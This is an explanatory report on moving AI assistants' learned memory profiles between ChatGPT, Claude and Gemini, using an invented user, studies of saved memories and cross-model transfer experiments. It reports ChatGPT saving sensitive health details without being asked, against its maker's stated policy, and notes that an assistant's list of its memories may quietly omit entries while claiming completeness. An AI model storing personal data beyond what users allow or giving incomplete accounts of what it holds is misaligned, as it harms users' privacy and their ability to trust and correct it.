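# Moving a learned preference profile from one AI assistant to another

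## What a learned preference profile is and how it can move

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep records about the people who use them. A *learned preference profile* is the record an assistant uses to adapt to one user, including what it has inferred about the person's tastes, character and values. It may also hold a name, a job, a preferred tone and a half-finished project. *Memory* is the product feature that creates, stores and reuses such a record across conversations.

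People switch assistants, and some use several at once. A new assistant starts with no record of the user, who must either explain everything again or transfer the old record. *Data portability* is a person's ability to obtain their data in reusable form and pass it to another service. People have been able to move email, calendars and address books this way for decades. A learned profile is a harder case because it contains not only what the user typed but also conclusions the assistant drew about them, which they may never have seen.

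### Stated, observed and inferred data

In 2014 a roundtable of privacy experts at the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, sorted personal data by how it originates. *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* builds on that scheme by separating raw data, which a person provides or a service observes, from generated data, which a service derives or infers. For assistants, three labels are enough: stated data is what the user said, observed data is what the system recorded of the user's behaviour, and inferred data is what the system concluded from either.

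Portability schemes have usually covered raw data but not the data a service generates from it. *Digging in on personal AI portability*, a 2024 essay from the Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes data transfers, takes the same approach. Users could take their prompts, the assistant's replies and recordings of their own activity, but not the data that a service derives internally and keeps for its own use. The essay also notes that a company could get around this rule by running everything through proprietary processing and discarding the originals, which would leave nothing to port. Memory features already do this kind of processing when they turn conversations into conclusions about the user, although users can usually still download the chats.

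Hanna, an invented user, runs deliveries for a furniture company and has two young children. After a year of chats, her assistant has five entries about her.

| Entry | Where it came from | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | Hanna said so when asking for recipes | Stated |
| Likes short answers | She stopped long replies midway, or asked for a shorter version, in most of her chats | Observed |
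| Anxious about money | Repeated late-night questions about mortgage rates and emergency savings | Inferred |
| Plans to resign in March; nobody at work knows | She said so in confidence | Stated |
| Puts family before career | She asked for help with an email turning down a promotion in Rotterdam | Inferred |

The log of stopped replies is observed data in the strict sense, but the entry saying that the user likes short answers is already a small inference from it. In a similar case from *MAPLE* (Piskala, 2026), a design that splits memory, learning and personalization into separate components, a user who skips introductions may find them condescending or may only be short of time.

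"Puts family before career" is even less reliable. Hanna's email to her boss gave her children's bedtimes as the reason for refusing Rotterdam, and the assistant believed it. Her plan to resign explains the refusal equally well, since few people accept a promotion at a company they are about to leave. Nobody could work this out from the entry without its *provenance*, a record of where a profile entry came from, when, and whether the user stated it or a model inferred it.

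### Preferences, traits and values

The entries also differ in how broadly they describe Hanna. A preference is a liking for one option over another in a fairly narrow setting, such as short answers over long ones. The assistant can test it easily by writing a long reply and seeing whether Hanna complains. A trait is a lasting disposition that shows across many settings. If Hanna is anxious about money, the anxiety should show in her questions about holidays and school shoes as well as mortgages. A few weeks of worry before she signs a loan would not be enough to establish the trait.

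A value is a judgement about what matters more when two good things conflict. "Family before career" describes which one Hanna would give up if she had to choose, but she seldom has to make that choice in ordinary chats. An assistant therefore has few chances to learn a value or to discover that it got one wrong. The word "vegetarian" does not show whether her diet is a matter of taste, ethical conviction or a doctor's order.

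Product vocabulary blurs these differences. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, uses "preferences" for a request never to mention Stan, a vegetarian diet and a home near San Francisco. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) argues that most personalization relies on short-term behavioural signals, which fail to represent people's real goals, constraints and long-term intent. If that is right, a profile is less reliable about values than about preferences, and mistakes about values would matter most to the person.

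### How memory works, step by step

When an AI assistant learns about a user, the underlying model almost never changes, as Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026). The model's billions of parameters stay fixed, and the application around it, which engineers call a harness, supplies notes along with each new message.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle with three operations, where M is the stored memory and φ is what the latest exchange produced. Formation picks out what may be worth keeping: M′ = F(M, φ). Evolution merges this with existing memory: M″ = E(M′). When the user writes again, retrieval selects the part of memory relevant to the new message o and the task Q: m = R(M″, o, Q). The model then replies using o, m and Q. Apart from the current chat, m is all the information the model has about Hanna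 at that moment.

Systems usually form a profile by giving a language model the conversation and a prompt that lists what to extract. These prompts differ a good deal. The one in *Memory-R2* (2026) asks for likes and dislikes, personal details and explicit plans, each tagged with the conversation turn it came from. *SGMem* (2025) limits extraction to explicit facts and forbids inference. *MemBubble* (2026) allows traits that the user's words imply, but only if a verbatim quotation supports them, and excludes passing emotions. MemoryBank, an older system whose prompt *ElasticMem* (2026) reprints, allows the most inference of the four. It asks for a summary of the user's personality traits and emotions, and for response strategies based on speculation.

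The *SGMem* prompt should produce a note that Hanna is declining a job when it is applied to her Rotterdam email, while MemoryBank's prompt encourages an inference about her values, such as "puts family before career". Whoever writes the prompt decides whether a profile contains inferred values.

Evolution handles duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. In OpenAI's example, the system rewrites an entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore in the past tense once the trip is over. Hanna's entry about March will need the same change in April.

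Retrieval often relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The system converts the new message into a vector q, compares it with the vector e of each stored entry, and picks the entries with the highest cosine similarity, q·e / (|q||e|). The score is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A question about where to take the team for lunch should retrieve "vegetarian". But similarity is a poor guide to whether an entry is discreet to mention. If Hanna asks for a spring staffing plan while her boss is looking at her screen, the resignation entry is highly relevant, and the score doesn't account for who is watching.

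The last step is to insert the relevant parts of the profile into the prompt. In Piskala's running example, a machine-learning engineer asks what a transformer is. The application retrieves her preference for code over prose and her knowledge of PyTorch, a programming library, and writes both into the prompt as plain text. It adds an instruction to adapt the style, and the model answers with code. On Piskala's own benchmark, replies took account of a user's traits 75% of the time with the full system, compared with 45% for a baseline with no memory.

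Errors pass through the same steps. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake. A system that infers too readily concludes that the user no longer has the allergy and saves that conclusion, which then affects later recommendations without the user ever seeing it.

### Four forms of a profile

The simplest form is the raw chat log. Anyone can read it and any language model can process it. But a year of chats is long and includes everything Hanna typed, even what she said about her colleagues. A new assistant that receives only the log must extract her preferences again using its own prompt, and the resulting profile may differ from the original.

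Readable text entries, like the five in the table, are short enough to check, and Piskala lists transparency and easy correction among their advantages. They are also the natural thing to move, because they are in ordinary language that a rival company's model can use directly in its prompt. The user may still not see everything, since OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the memory summary can omit details that ChatGPT draws on.

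People can't interpret numerical vectors by reading them. Where a vector only serves as an index to stored text, the user loses little by leaving it behind, since the new provider can compute a new one from the text. The provider would have to do this anyway, because two embedding models generally assign different numbers to the same sentence. Some research systems store the memory itself as numbers, in the model's hidden states or in compressed tokens that only the model can use. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes this latent memory as difficult to inspect, edit or trace back to a conversation.

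A provider can also tune weights to one person. The result may be an adapter, a small add-on to the model's parameters, or a reward model, a separate network that scores candidate replies as that person would. Neither contains a line reading "anxious about money" that Hanna could delete. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes memory in weights as efficient to run but often less transparent than external text and harder to edit safely. An adapter normally works only with the base model it modifies. A reward model is a little easier to move, because one that takes in text and returns a number can score replies from any model. However, the receiving company would have to agree to run someone else's network.

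Piskala notes that most production systems combine several forms of profile. Exporting only the text entries may therefore leave out part of the adaptation, and Hanna would notice only that the new assistant felt slightly off.

### Four ways to move it

The most familiar method is to *export* data from one service as a file or text and *import* it into another. Google lets people bring chats from other AI platforms into Gemini this way. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the imported chats then fall under Google's privacy policy, and Google uses them to improve its services, including to train its models.

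The old assistant can instead write a summary. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that the user pastes into the old assistant. The assistant should then list every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible, and the user pastes that list into Claude. Claude extracts its own entries from the list and may not retain personal details unrelated to work. Hanna's money worry could therefore be lost if the old assistant leaves it off the list or if the new one discards it. The prompt asks for confirmation that the list is complete, but this comes from the same assistant that wrote the list. However, Hanna can read the list and delete the line about March before she pastes it.

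In a *direct transfer*, the old service sends the data straight to the new one with the user's permission. Sharing a password would open the whole account, so services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one service to use part of their account at another. OAuth allows *scoped access*, which is permission to read or write only some entries, for a set purpose and time. The old service defines the available permissions, so Hanna could share entries about her diet and withhold those about her resignation only if it offers permissions that specific.

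The Data Transfer Initiative (2026) considers trust a bigger barrier here than data formats. AI can now write the code that translates one company's format into another's, but a service must still verify that whoever requests the data is legitimate. Companies have often had to arrange this separately with each partner.

A *shared store* keeps the profile in one place, where several assistants can consult it. In *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, Shah, South and colleagues (2025) propose such a store, the Human Context Protocol, a layer of preferences that users express in natural language, share selectively and can withdraw. It would hold what Hanna chose to put there, but the assistant's inferences about her would stay with the old provider unless somebody copied them across. The Next Web's *LLMs remember your code, not your life* describes a version built from existing components, in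 which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all access the same user-owned documents.

The link in that arrangement is the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data stores. In Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, whoever holds the data runs an MCP server, and the assistant's application is the client. The client gets a list of the server's tools and adds it to the text the model reads. If the model responds with a request to use one, such as a search of Hanna's food preferences, the client passes the request to the server. The server runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to write its reply. Under the version released in July 2026, each request includes its own protocol version and client identity, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. The protocol's maintainers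 report nearly half a billion downloads a month of their main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP specifies how client and server communicate, but not what a preference entry should look like or which assistants should see it. If an assistant keeps a copy of an entry it has read, withdrawing permission stops only future reading. The Data Transfer Initiative adds that an AI agent with access to personal data can mishandle it, especially under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads.

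### Whether it should travel, and under whose control

Hanna's diet would be useful to almost any assistant, but her plan to resign could seriously harm her if it reached one that her employer runs. Removing that entry may not protect her, because the plan could still be guessed from her money worry and her refusal of Rotterdam. Removal would also leave the new assistant with the inference that she "puts family before career" but without the best evidence against it.

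Control of the profile is a problem even if the profile never moves. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on AI systems with lasting memory and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored information than to governing, repairing or giving it up. The survey asks of each stored item, among other things, what permits it to influence an action, who may use it, where it came from and whether anyone can undo its effects. Hanna has the most obvious claim to answer these questions about her own profile, but she cannot inspect weights, and she may be a poor judge of whether she is anxious about money. Should the profile follow her to another assistant, and who else may read, edit or audit it?

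## What assistants store about people and what their transfer tools carry

Hanna is invented, but real profiles contain similar entries. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users, along with the conversations behind them. This let them check what prompted each entry, what it contained and how closely it followed the user's own words.

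### 2,050 memories from ChatGPT

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants needed at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and at least 90 days of active use. They requested copies of their ChatGPT data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, and donated the copies to the project. The analysis covers 80 donors. Fifty-eight were men, two thirds were under 35, and nearly all lived in the United States or Western Europe.

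ChatGPT saved memories by calling an internal tool named "bio", and each call left a message in the conversation file. The researchers searched for these messages and traced each one back to what the user had just typed. They found 2,050 entries for 65 of the 80 donors, in 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every eleven messages. The tool also handled updates, so the entries may include several versions of the same fact.

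Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a request. The researchers detected requests by matching keywords such as "remember", "save" and "store". The keywords they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the researchers may have missed requests in Italian or German. They may also have counted a few messages that used "store" to mean a shop. The main result would hold even if the true share of requests were three times as high, because ChatGPT would still have created nearly nine in ten entries without one. OpenAI had also explained on its help page that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request.

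The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check the entries for personal data using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of entries, and in 7% it found data from the special categories that the law protects more strictly, most often health. About a third of participants had health information in their memories. When two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time, so these percentages are rough.

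The GDPR also covers more than the 28%, because it treats any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. Even "likes short answers" relates to Hanna once it is stored in her account. GPT-4o seems to have looked for more obvious identifiers, such as names.

The sensitive entries seem inconsistent with OpenAI's policy. The company said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. About 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, but users requested only 84 entries of any kind. Even if all 84 were sensitive, that would leave at least 50 or so sensitive entries for which the researchers detected no request.

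GPT-4o also labelled the entries for psychological content, using seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. It found at least one category in 52% of entries. The researchers' labels matched GPT-4o's much better here, at 93%. One entry recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another a fear of failure in major career decisions.

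Most of the psychological entries were less intimate than that. Desires appeared in 73% of them, and the category includes everyday preferences and goals, so Hanna's liking for short answers would probably count. Emotions appeared in 14% and beliefs, which in this scheme include values, in 11%. Entries recording a belief or value made up only about 6% of the whole collection. If other profiles are similar, entries like "puts family before career" are a small part of what a transfer would move.

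### Faithful to the conversation

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users said, but the figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's full history. When they compared entries with only the message that triggered them, the average was 47%. A longer text will contain more of an entry's words whatever the entry claims. The full history also included earlier memories, so an entry that repeated an old mistake would look well grounded.

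In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the full history on a five-point scale. It classed 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, one user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some apparently unsupported entries may still be accurate, because GPT-4o had no access to the files that users had uploaded. In one case, ChatGPT had saved a name that probably came from an attached CV.

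Both tests compare an entry with a transcript rather than with the person. GPT-4o would probably accept "puts family before career" as a reasonable inference from Hanna's email about Rotterdam. If her plan to resign was the real reason, the entry would be wrong about her even though the email supports it.

The study covers only ChatGPT, and only its list of saved memories. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on past chats outside that list. The researchers' search for bio messages could not capture this, and the product has changed again since.

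### How the products changed

*A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how companies have marketed memory since OpenAI introduced it in February 2024. OpenAI first promised that users would not have to repeat information. Google followed with "Saved info" for Gemini in November 2024, and Microsoft with Copilot Memory in April 2025. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, promised that Copilot would remember people themselves as well as their words. Six days later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to past chats, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, looked forward to systems that get to know people over their lives. Gaertner argues that the companies moved from selling information storage to selling the experience of being known, but acknowledges that marketing copy is not evidence of how the systems work.

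In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's list of saved memories with a profile that a background process writes from past conversations and keeps revising. OpenAI said that saved memories went stale and that using them was like talking to someone who had taken only a few notes. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* reported that subscribers in the United States got the new profile first.

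Users now see this profile as a written summary. AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026) describes one account's summary from September 2026, which read like a short biography and included several details the account holder had never asked ChatGPT to remember. AI Toolbox sells software for exporting chats, so it has an interest in pointing out what ChatGPT lacks, but its description fits OpenAI's own.

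OpenAI reports that the new system is more accurate. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the company's scores for factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and those for adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Despite these large gains, ChatGPT still fails to follow preferences in more than a quarter of OpenAI's own tests. If a preference has no effect in a new assistant, the transfer may not be to blame, because the old assistant may not have followed it reliably either.

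Assistants had memory before they had tools to import it. Anthropic released an updated version of its import tool for Claude in March 2026, according to the news site TechYes. Google announced its own tool on 26 March (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* describes the feature as borrowed from Anthropic. Google was still promoting it in November, in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026).

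### What users can see, correct and move

The three assistants with the best-documented tools differ most in how much of the profile they show.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | A summary that may omit details, plus sources under some replies | The memory exactly as Claude sees it, according to Anthropic | Imported chats, and a new chat holding any imported summary |
| Correct | Type a correction, delete an item, or ask ChatGPT not to mention it | Type what to change or remove, or ask in a chat | Delete one imported chat or a whole import |
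| Take out | Download chats as a ZIP file; copy the memory by hand | Download chats; copy the memory by hand | Ask for the memory in a chat and copy the reply |
| Bring in | Paste a summary and ask ChatGPT to remember it | Paste a summary into an import box | Paste a summary, or upload a ZIP file of chats |

The ChatGPT entry in the last row comes from a 2026 post on PebbleFlow's company blog, *AI memory belongs on your device*, which reported that ChatGPT had no memory importer of its own.

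Meta AI had a memory by January 2025. Users could delete what it remembered, but they could not opt out of personalization, according to a Meta spokesperson cited by TechYes. Meta AI could also use the home location on a person's Facebook profile and the videos they had recently watched. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta was accepting chat files from other services by October 2026.

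Correcting a memory can take more work than the table shows. ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. If Hanna wants to remove "anxious about money" completely, OpenAI advises deleting the information everywhere it appears. She may need to delete both her chats about mortgages and a saved memory, because deleting one can leave the other in place. She can also choose "Don't mention this again", but that only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up.

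### One transfer, step by step

To move to Claude by copy and paste, a user gives their old assistant a prompt from Anthropic that requests a list of its memories about them. Each entry should give the date, if there is one, followed by the content of the memory. The list should cover the user's instructions about how to respond, personal details, projects and goals, tools, preferences and corrections, and anything else. The prompt includes the line "Do not summarize, group, or omit any entries."

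The prompt has no field for whether Hanna stated something or the assistant inferred it, so the list omits most of this information unless the old assistant adds it unprompted. The prompt also asks for context "learned" from past conversations, which leaves room for the assistant to draw new conclusions as it writes. A language model composes the list rather than copying it from a database, so the wording may change if Hanna asks again.

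Hanna deletes the line about March, pastes the rest into Claude's import box and clicks "Add to memory". Claude then writes its own entries, which focus on work because Anthropic designed its memory that way. The table shows one plausible transfer of Hanna's five entries.

| Old profile | Line in the list | New entry in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | Vegetarian | None, as it has nothing to do with work |
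| Likes short answers | Instruction: keep answers short | Wants short answers |
| Anxious about money | Often asks about mortgage rates and emergency savings | None |
| Plans to resign in March; nobody at work knows | Goal: leave current job in March | None, because Hanna deleted the line |
| Puts family before career | Turned down a promotion in Rotterdam because of her children's bedtimes | Puts family before career moves |

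The second entry is something Hanna's assistant observed. She never told it to keep its answers short, but Anthropic's prompt has a category for instructions, and the preference fits there. Claude then receives the preference as an instruction and might give her a three-line answer when she asks for a detailed contract review.

The money entry changes in a more helpful way before it disappears. The new wording records that Hanna often asks about mortgages in her chats, which could mean she is anxious or simply buying a house.

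For the last entry, the old assistant follows the instruction to keep Hanna's words where possible and recovers the reason she gave in her email. This is better evidence than the original entry, but Claude makes the same inference from it that the old assistant made, and Hanna has deleted the one line that might have prevented this. The work filter makes the result worse by removing "vegetarian", which she stated outright, and keeping a doubtful claim about her values because it concerns her job.

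Hanna can catch some of this after the import by reading the new entries in Claude's settings or clicking a button that starts a chat asking what Claude has learned. Anthropic calls the import feature experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in what users import.

Gemini's memory import also starts with a prompt and a paste. Gemini then creates a new chat from the pasted text and draws on it later. Google's launch image shows a pasted "User Onboarding Memory Log", whose text includes the phrase "a durable synthesis" to describe its record of one person's memories. Gaertner objects that a system, not a person, assembled this synthesis from remarks made over months, and that it records what the system took the person to mean. The image is a mock-up, so it shows what Google considered a good result rather than what users get.

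### Moving the whole archive

Gemini's other import tool uses chat history instead of a summary. Hanna downloads her chats from the old assistant as a ZIP file and uploads it to Gemini. This is slower. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link then expires after 24 hours. Google accepts files of up to 5 GB and may need another day to process them. PebbleFlow's post adds that attachments and images do not transfer.

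An archive preserves evidence that a summary omits. Gemini would receive both the Rotterdam email and the chat in which Hanna revealed her plan to resign, and could infer from the two together that the family explanation was doubtful. But Hanna would find a year of conversations much harder to check for private details than a short list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit, has built Selective Memory, a tool that helps users filter an archive before moving it.

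It is less clear how much an imported archive changes Gemini's behaviour. Sanglaji presents it as a way to continue old conversations and to give Gemini details that a short list of facts would miss. But Particle News' *Google rolls out Gemini tools to import memories and chats* reported that imported chats do not automatically shape new replies. If so, Gemini could still write long answers after importing hundreds of conversations in which Hanna cut off a long answer. The pasted summary contains much less information but is meant specifically to shape later replies.

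The archive also lets the receiving company build a profile of its own. Dash and colleagues tested how hard this would be by giving freely available models examples from only five users and having the models predict which memories ChatGPT would write from other messages. For English-speaking users, the best model's predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to ChatGPT's actual memories. The models needed less than half a second per message.

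The researchers also had the models extract memories from every message they tested, including the many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of entries with sensitive content rose modestly, from 28% to between 32% and 35%, but there were far more entries, so the total amount of sensitive information would grow much more than the share did. If a user hands over an archive, the new assistant can also extract memories from messages the old one saved nothing from.

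One proposed defence is to rewrite messages before sending them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewritten versions less revealing than the originals. Rewriting does not protect messages already in the archive.

### Whether imports lag behind exports

In *Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable*, written for CDT in June 2026, Kevin Bankston argued that chatbots' import tools lag behind their export tools. This holds for whole conversations, which most major chatbots let users download but far fewer let them import. Google and Meta accept chat files, while Claude accepts a summary.

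A user can upload exported conversations to a new ChatGPT account, but only as a file that ChatGPT can consult in one chat. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* says that this does not rebuild the chat history or transfer memories and custom instructions. A user who opens a second ChatGPT account therefore has much the same problem as one who switches to a rival assistant.

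A learned profile, by contrast, is easier to import than to export. Claude and Gemini each have a dedicated box for importing one, but exporting one from Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT means copying text from a settings page or a chat. AI Toolbox found no download button on ChatGPT's memory summary, and OpenAI says its ZIP file contains chat history and "other relevant account data" but doesn't mention memory.

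The history of the two kinds of tool may explain the difference. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) credits the GDPR with creating a general expectation that people can download their data, which would account for the chat exports. Memory imports bring in customers, so companies have a reason to build them even without legal pressure. The same article welcomes Anthropic's experiments with memory transfers but expresses hope that companies will keep offering raw data as well. If summaries replaced raw data, users would lose the evidence they need to challenge an inference.

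It also describes direct transfers between services as still a work in progress, with few exceptions. In practice, users have to move the data themselves. Google's tools for doing this were unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Most of the people who donated their memories to Dash and colleagues lived in Europe, so they could export their data from ChatGPT but not import it into Gemini with these tools.

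### What the companies do not display

Help pages and donated files contain only what a company chooses to show or hand over. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources the company does not display individually. The sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use some context for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations. Anthropic goes further, promising that users can view Claude's memory exactly as Claude sees it, but an outsider cannot confirm this from the settings page.

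The change to ChatGPT's memory in 2026 has probably made independent checks harder. Dash and colleagues could reconstruct saved memories because each one left a message in a conversation file. A process that revises a profile in the background need not leave such a record, and researchers may find no single message to link to a conclusion.

Some personalization may come from data an assistant looks up as needed rather than from a stored profile. With permission, Gemini can use a person's Gmail, photos and search history. If it mentions that Hanna's son has a dentist's appointment on Thursday, it may have just found the reminder in her inbox. A summary for another assistant might include that appointment, but it would not give that assistant access to the inbox, so the assistant couldn't find next month's appointment there.

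Finally, suppose the list Hanna's old assistant writes for her does not include "anxious about money". The assistant may have deleted the entry as out of date, left it out because it seemed tactless, or replaced it with something the company does not display. Hanna would see the same list in each case.

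## Experiments on whether a profile works in another model

After Hanna's move to Claude, her profile there records that she wants short answers and puts family before career moves. Claude may apply these preferences differently than her old assistant did. For example, one model might cut every reply to three lines, while another only drops the greeting. Researchers have tested this by giving a profile written by one model to a different model and measuring how good the answers are.

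### Scoring an answer for one person

Researchers usually measure preferences with a reward model. An ordinary reward model computes r(x, y), the score of answer y to request x, which is the same for every user. A personalised one also takes the user's profile p and computes r(x, y, p).

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn these scores into a prediction about which of two answers the person will choose:

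P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁, p) − r(x, y₂, p)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability. Suppose Hanna asks about parental leave, and the model gives a short answer a score of 2 and a long one a score of 1. It predicts that she will choose the short one with probability σ(1), or about 73%. Training adjusts the model's scores so that such predictions fit the choices people made.

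Without a profile, the model has to make the same prediction for two people who disagree. Nam and colleagues show this with simulated users, half of whom prefer to hear about dogs and half about cats. A reward model with no profile predicted their choices correctly 44% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With a learned text summary of each user, accuracy was 99.8%.

### Text, vectors and tuned weights

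The profile p can be a paragraph of text, a vector or a set of tuned weights. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for text, which any language model can read in its prompt. Tuned weights normally work only with the model they modify. Vectors have much the same problem, because a direction that represents brevity in one model may have no meaning in another, and the two models' vectors may differ in their number of dimensions.

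Vectors learned for one model can be converted for use in another. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Start Over*, worked with soft prompts, which are short vectors that a system learns for each user and inserts alongside the text. They trained a small network to convert soft prompts for a one-billion-parameter Llama model into soft prompts for the three-billion-parameter version. They then predicted how people would rate films on Amazon, from one to five stars. The typical error was 0.91 stars with converted prompts, 0.94 with prompts retrained from scratch and 1.24 with random ones. A version trained on 2,000 users took about half an hour instead of 24 hours.

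However, the converter learns from many users' soft prompts and their ratings. A company that upgrades its own model has both, but Hanna has only her own vector, so she would need her old and new providers to build a converter together. *MIGRO* (2026) describes a memory system that can move from one model family to another, and reports that matching the length of the vectors is not enough. The system also has to combine word fragments from the old model into representations that the new one can use. With this step, every model tested gave better answers with the transferred memory than with no memory.

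### How much of the benefit survives

The simplest way to measure a transfer is to compare how much the profile improves replies in the old model with how much it improves them in the new one. The numbers below are invented counts of how many replies out of 100 Hanna would be happy with.

| | No profile | Old assistant's profile | Profile the new assistant wrote from the same chats |
|---|---|---|---|
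| Old assistant | 50 | 70 | – |
| New assistant | 64 | 76 | 79 |

The profile gives Hanna 20 more good replies in the old assistant and 12 more in the new one, so the share retained is 12/20, or 60%. She still gets more good replies after switching, 76 instead of 70. The new assistant is better even without the profile, which leaves the profile less to improve.

The last column helps show whether the transfer itself lost anything. A profile written by the new assistant would have given her 15 more good replies, and the transferred one gave her 12 more, or 80% of that. On this measure, having a different model write the profile lost only a fifth of the possible benefit. A transfer can therefore look poor on one measure and fairly good on the other, so published percentages mean little unless the reader knows which comparison they use.

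### One history, two models

Goyal and Ray (2026) used the comparison with a model's own memory in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They scripted 48 synthetic histories and wrote 160 questions about each, covering facts, changes over time and contradictions. The correct answers were random codes, so a model could not have learned them in training, and a program could mark its responses exactly.

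The experiment used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model wrote two kinds of memory from every history, free-form notes and a set of facts in a fixed format such as "project A – deadline – Friday". Each then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other model's.

| Kind of memory | Model answering | Correct with its own memory | Correct with the other model's memory |
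|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-format facts | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed-format facts | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With Llama's notes, Qwen kept about 72% of the accuracy it had with its own. Llama's accuracy with Qwen's notes was about 126% of its accuracy with its own. The likely reason is that Qwen takes better notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5%. Averaged over both directions, the swap seemed to reduce accuracy very little, and Goyal and Ray's planned test for an average loss of more than five points found none. But a user switches in only one direction, so someone who leaves an assistant because it is bad at remembering things takes its bad notes to the new one.

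The fixed format transferred almost perfectly, but it had an advantage because Goyal and Ray designed it from the same fields they had used to script the histories, so every fact had a place. Hanna's diet would fit such a format easily, but "Puts family before career" would need a field planned in advance, and probably another for the evidence.

About 80% of the notes' shortfall arose when the model wrote them, because facts were missing or damaged. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style recovered none of it, although that test was incomplete. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, found that wording does matter, as answers varied when they gave different models reworded versions of the same memory. They then trained two language models to adapt memories to the model writing or reading them, which improved results on three sets of multi-step factual questions. The two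 findings are compatible because better wording can help a model use a fact in the notes but can't restore one that was left out.

Qwen reached 90% of the target accuracy for 34 of the 48 histories when it rebuilt the notes from the full transcript, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama did not reach that level for any history because it hit its output limit every time. Neither model reached it for any history when working from the old notes alone. This is a further reason to move the whole chat archive, even though it contains private details.

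A later experiment, reported in *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a more encouraging figure. The researchers generated a year of emails, messages, calendar entries and other records for each synthetic person. An assistant's memory then derived 48 items about each person. Most were simple facts, such as an employer or a due date, but six depended on the person's own definitions. For instance, an "important contact" might be anyone with at least a set number of one-off meetings in recent weeks.

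In three tests of switching models, at least 97% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. This figure is not directly comparable with Goyal and Ray's results, because it excludes answers that were already wrong, and the models were all Qwen models or close relatives. Items that used personal definitions made up only an eighth of the total but 32 of the 41 failures. Personal definitions, such as what a person means by "important", seem to be harder to carry over than facts such as where they work.

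Xu and colleagues also exported a memory to a second system. The second system performed exactly as well as the original if the export included a record of what each item depended on. Without this record, it detected no later changes, so a list of important contacts based on meetings would have stayed the same after the meetings stopped. The text that people paste between today's assistants contains no such record. The two systems also shared a data model, and rival products may not.

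These losses may be smaller in the models behind commercial assistants, which are much larger than Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. When Xu and colleagues supplied all the relevant records, Qwen3.5-9B got 36.8% of the changed definition items right, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 94.4%.

### Learned summaries in unfamiliar models

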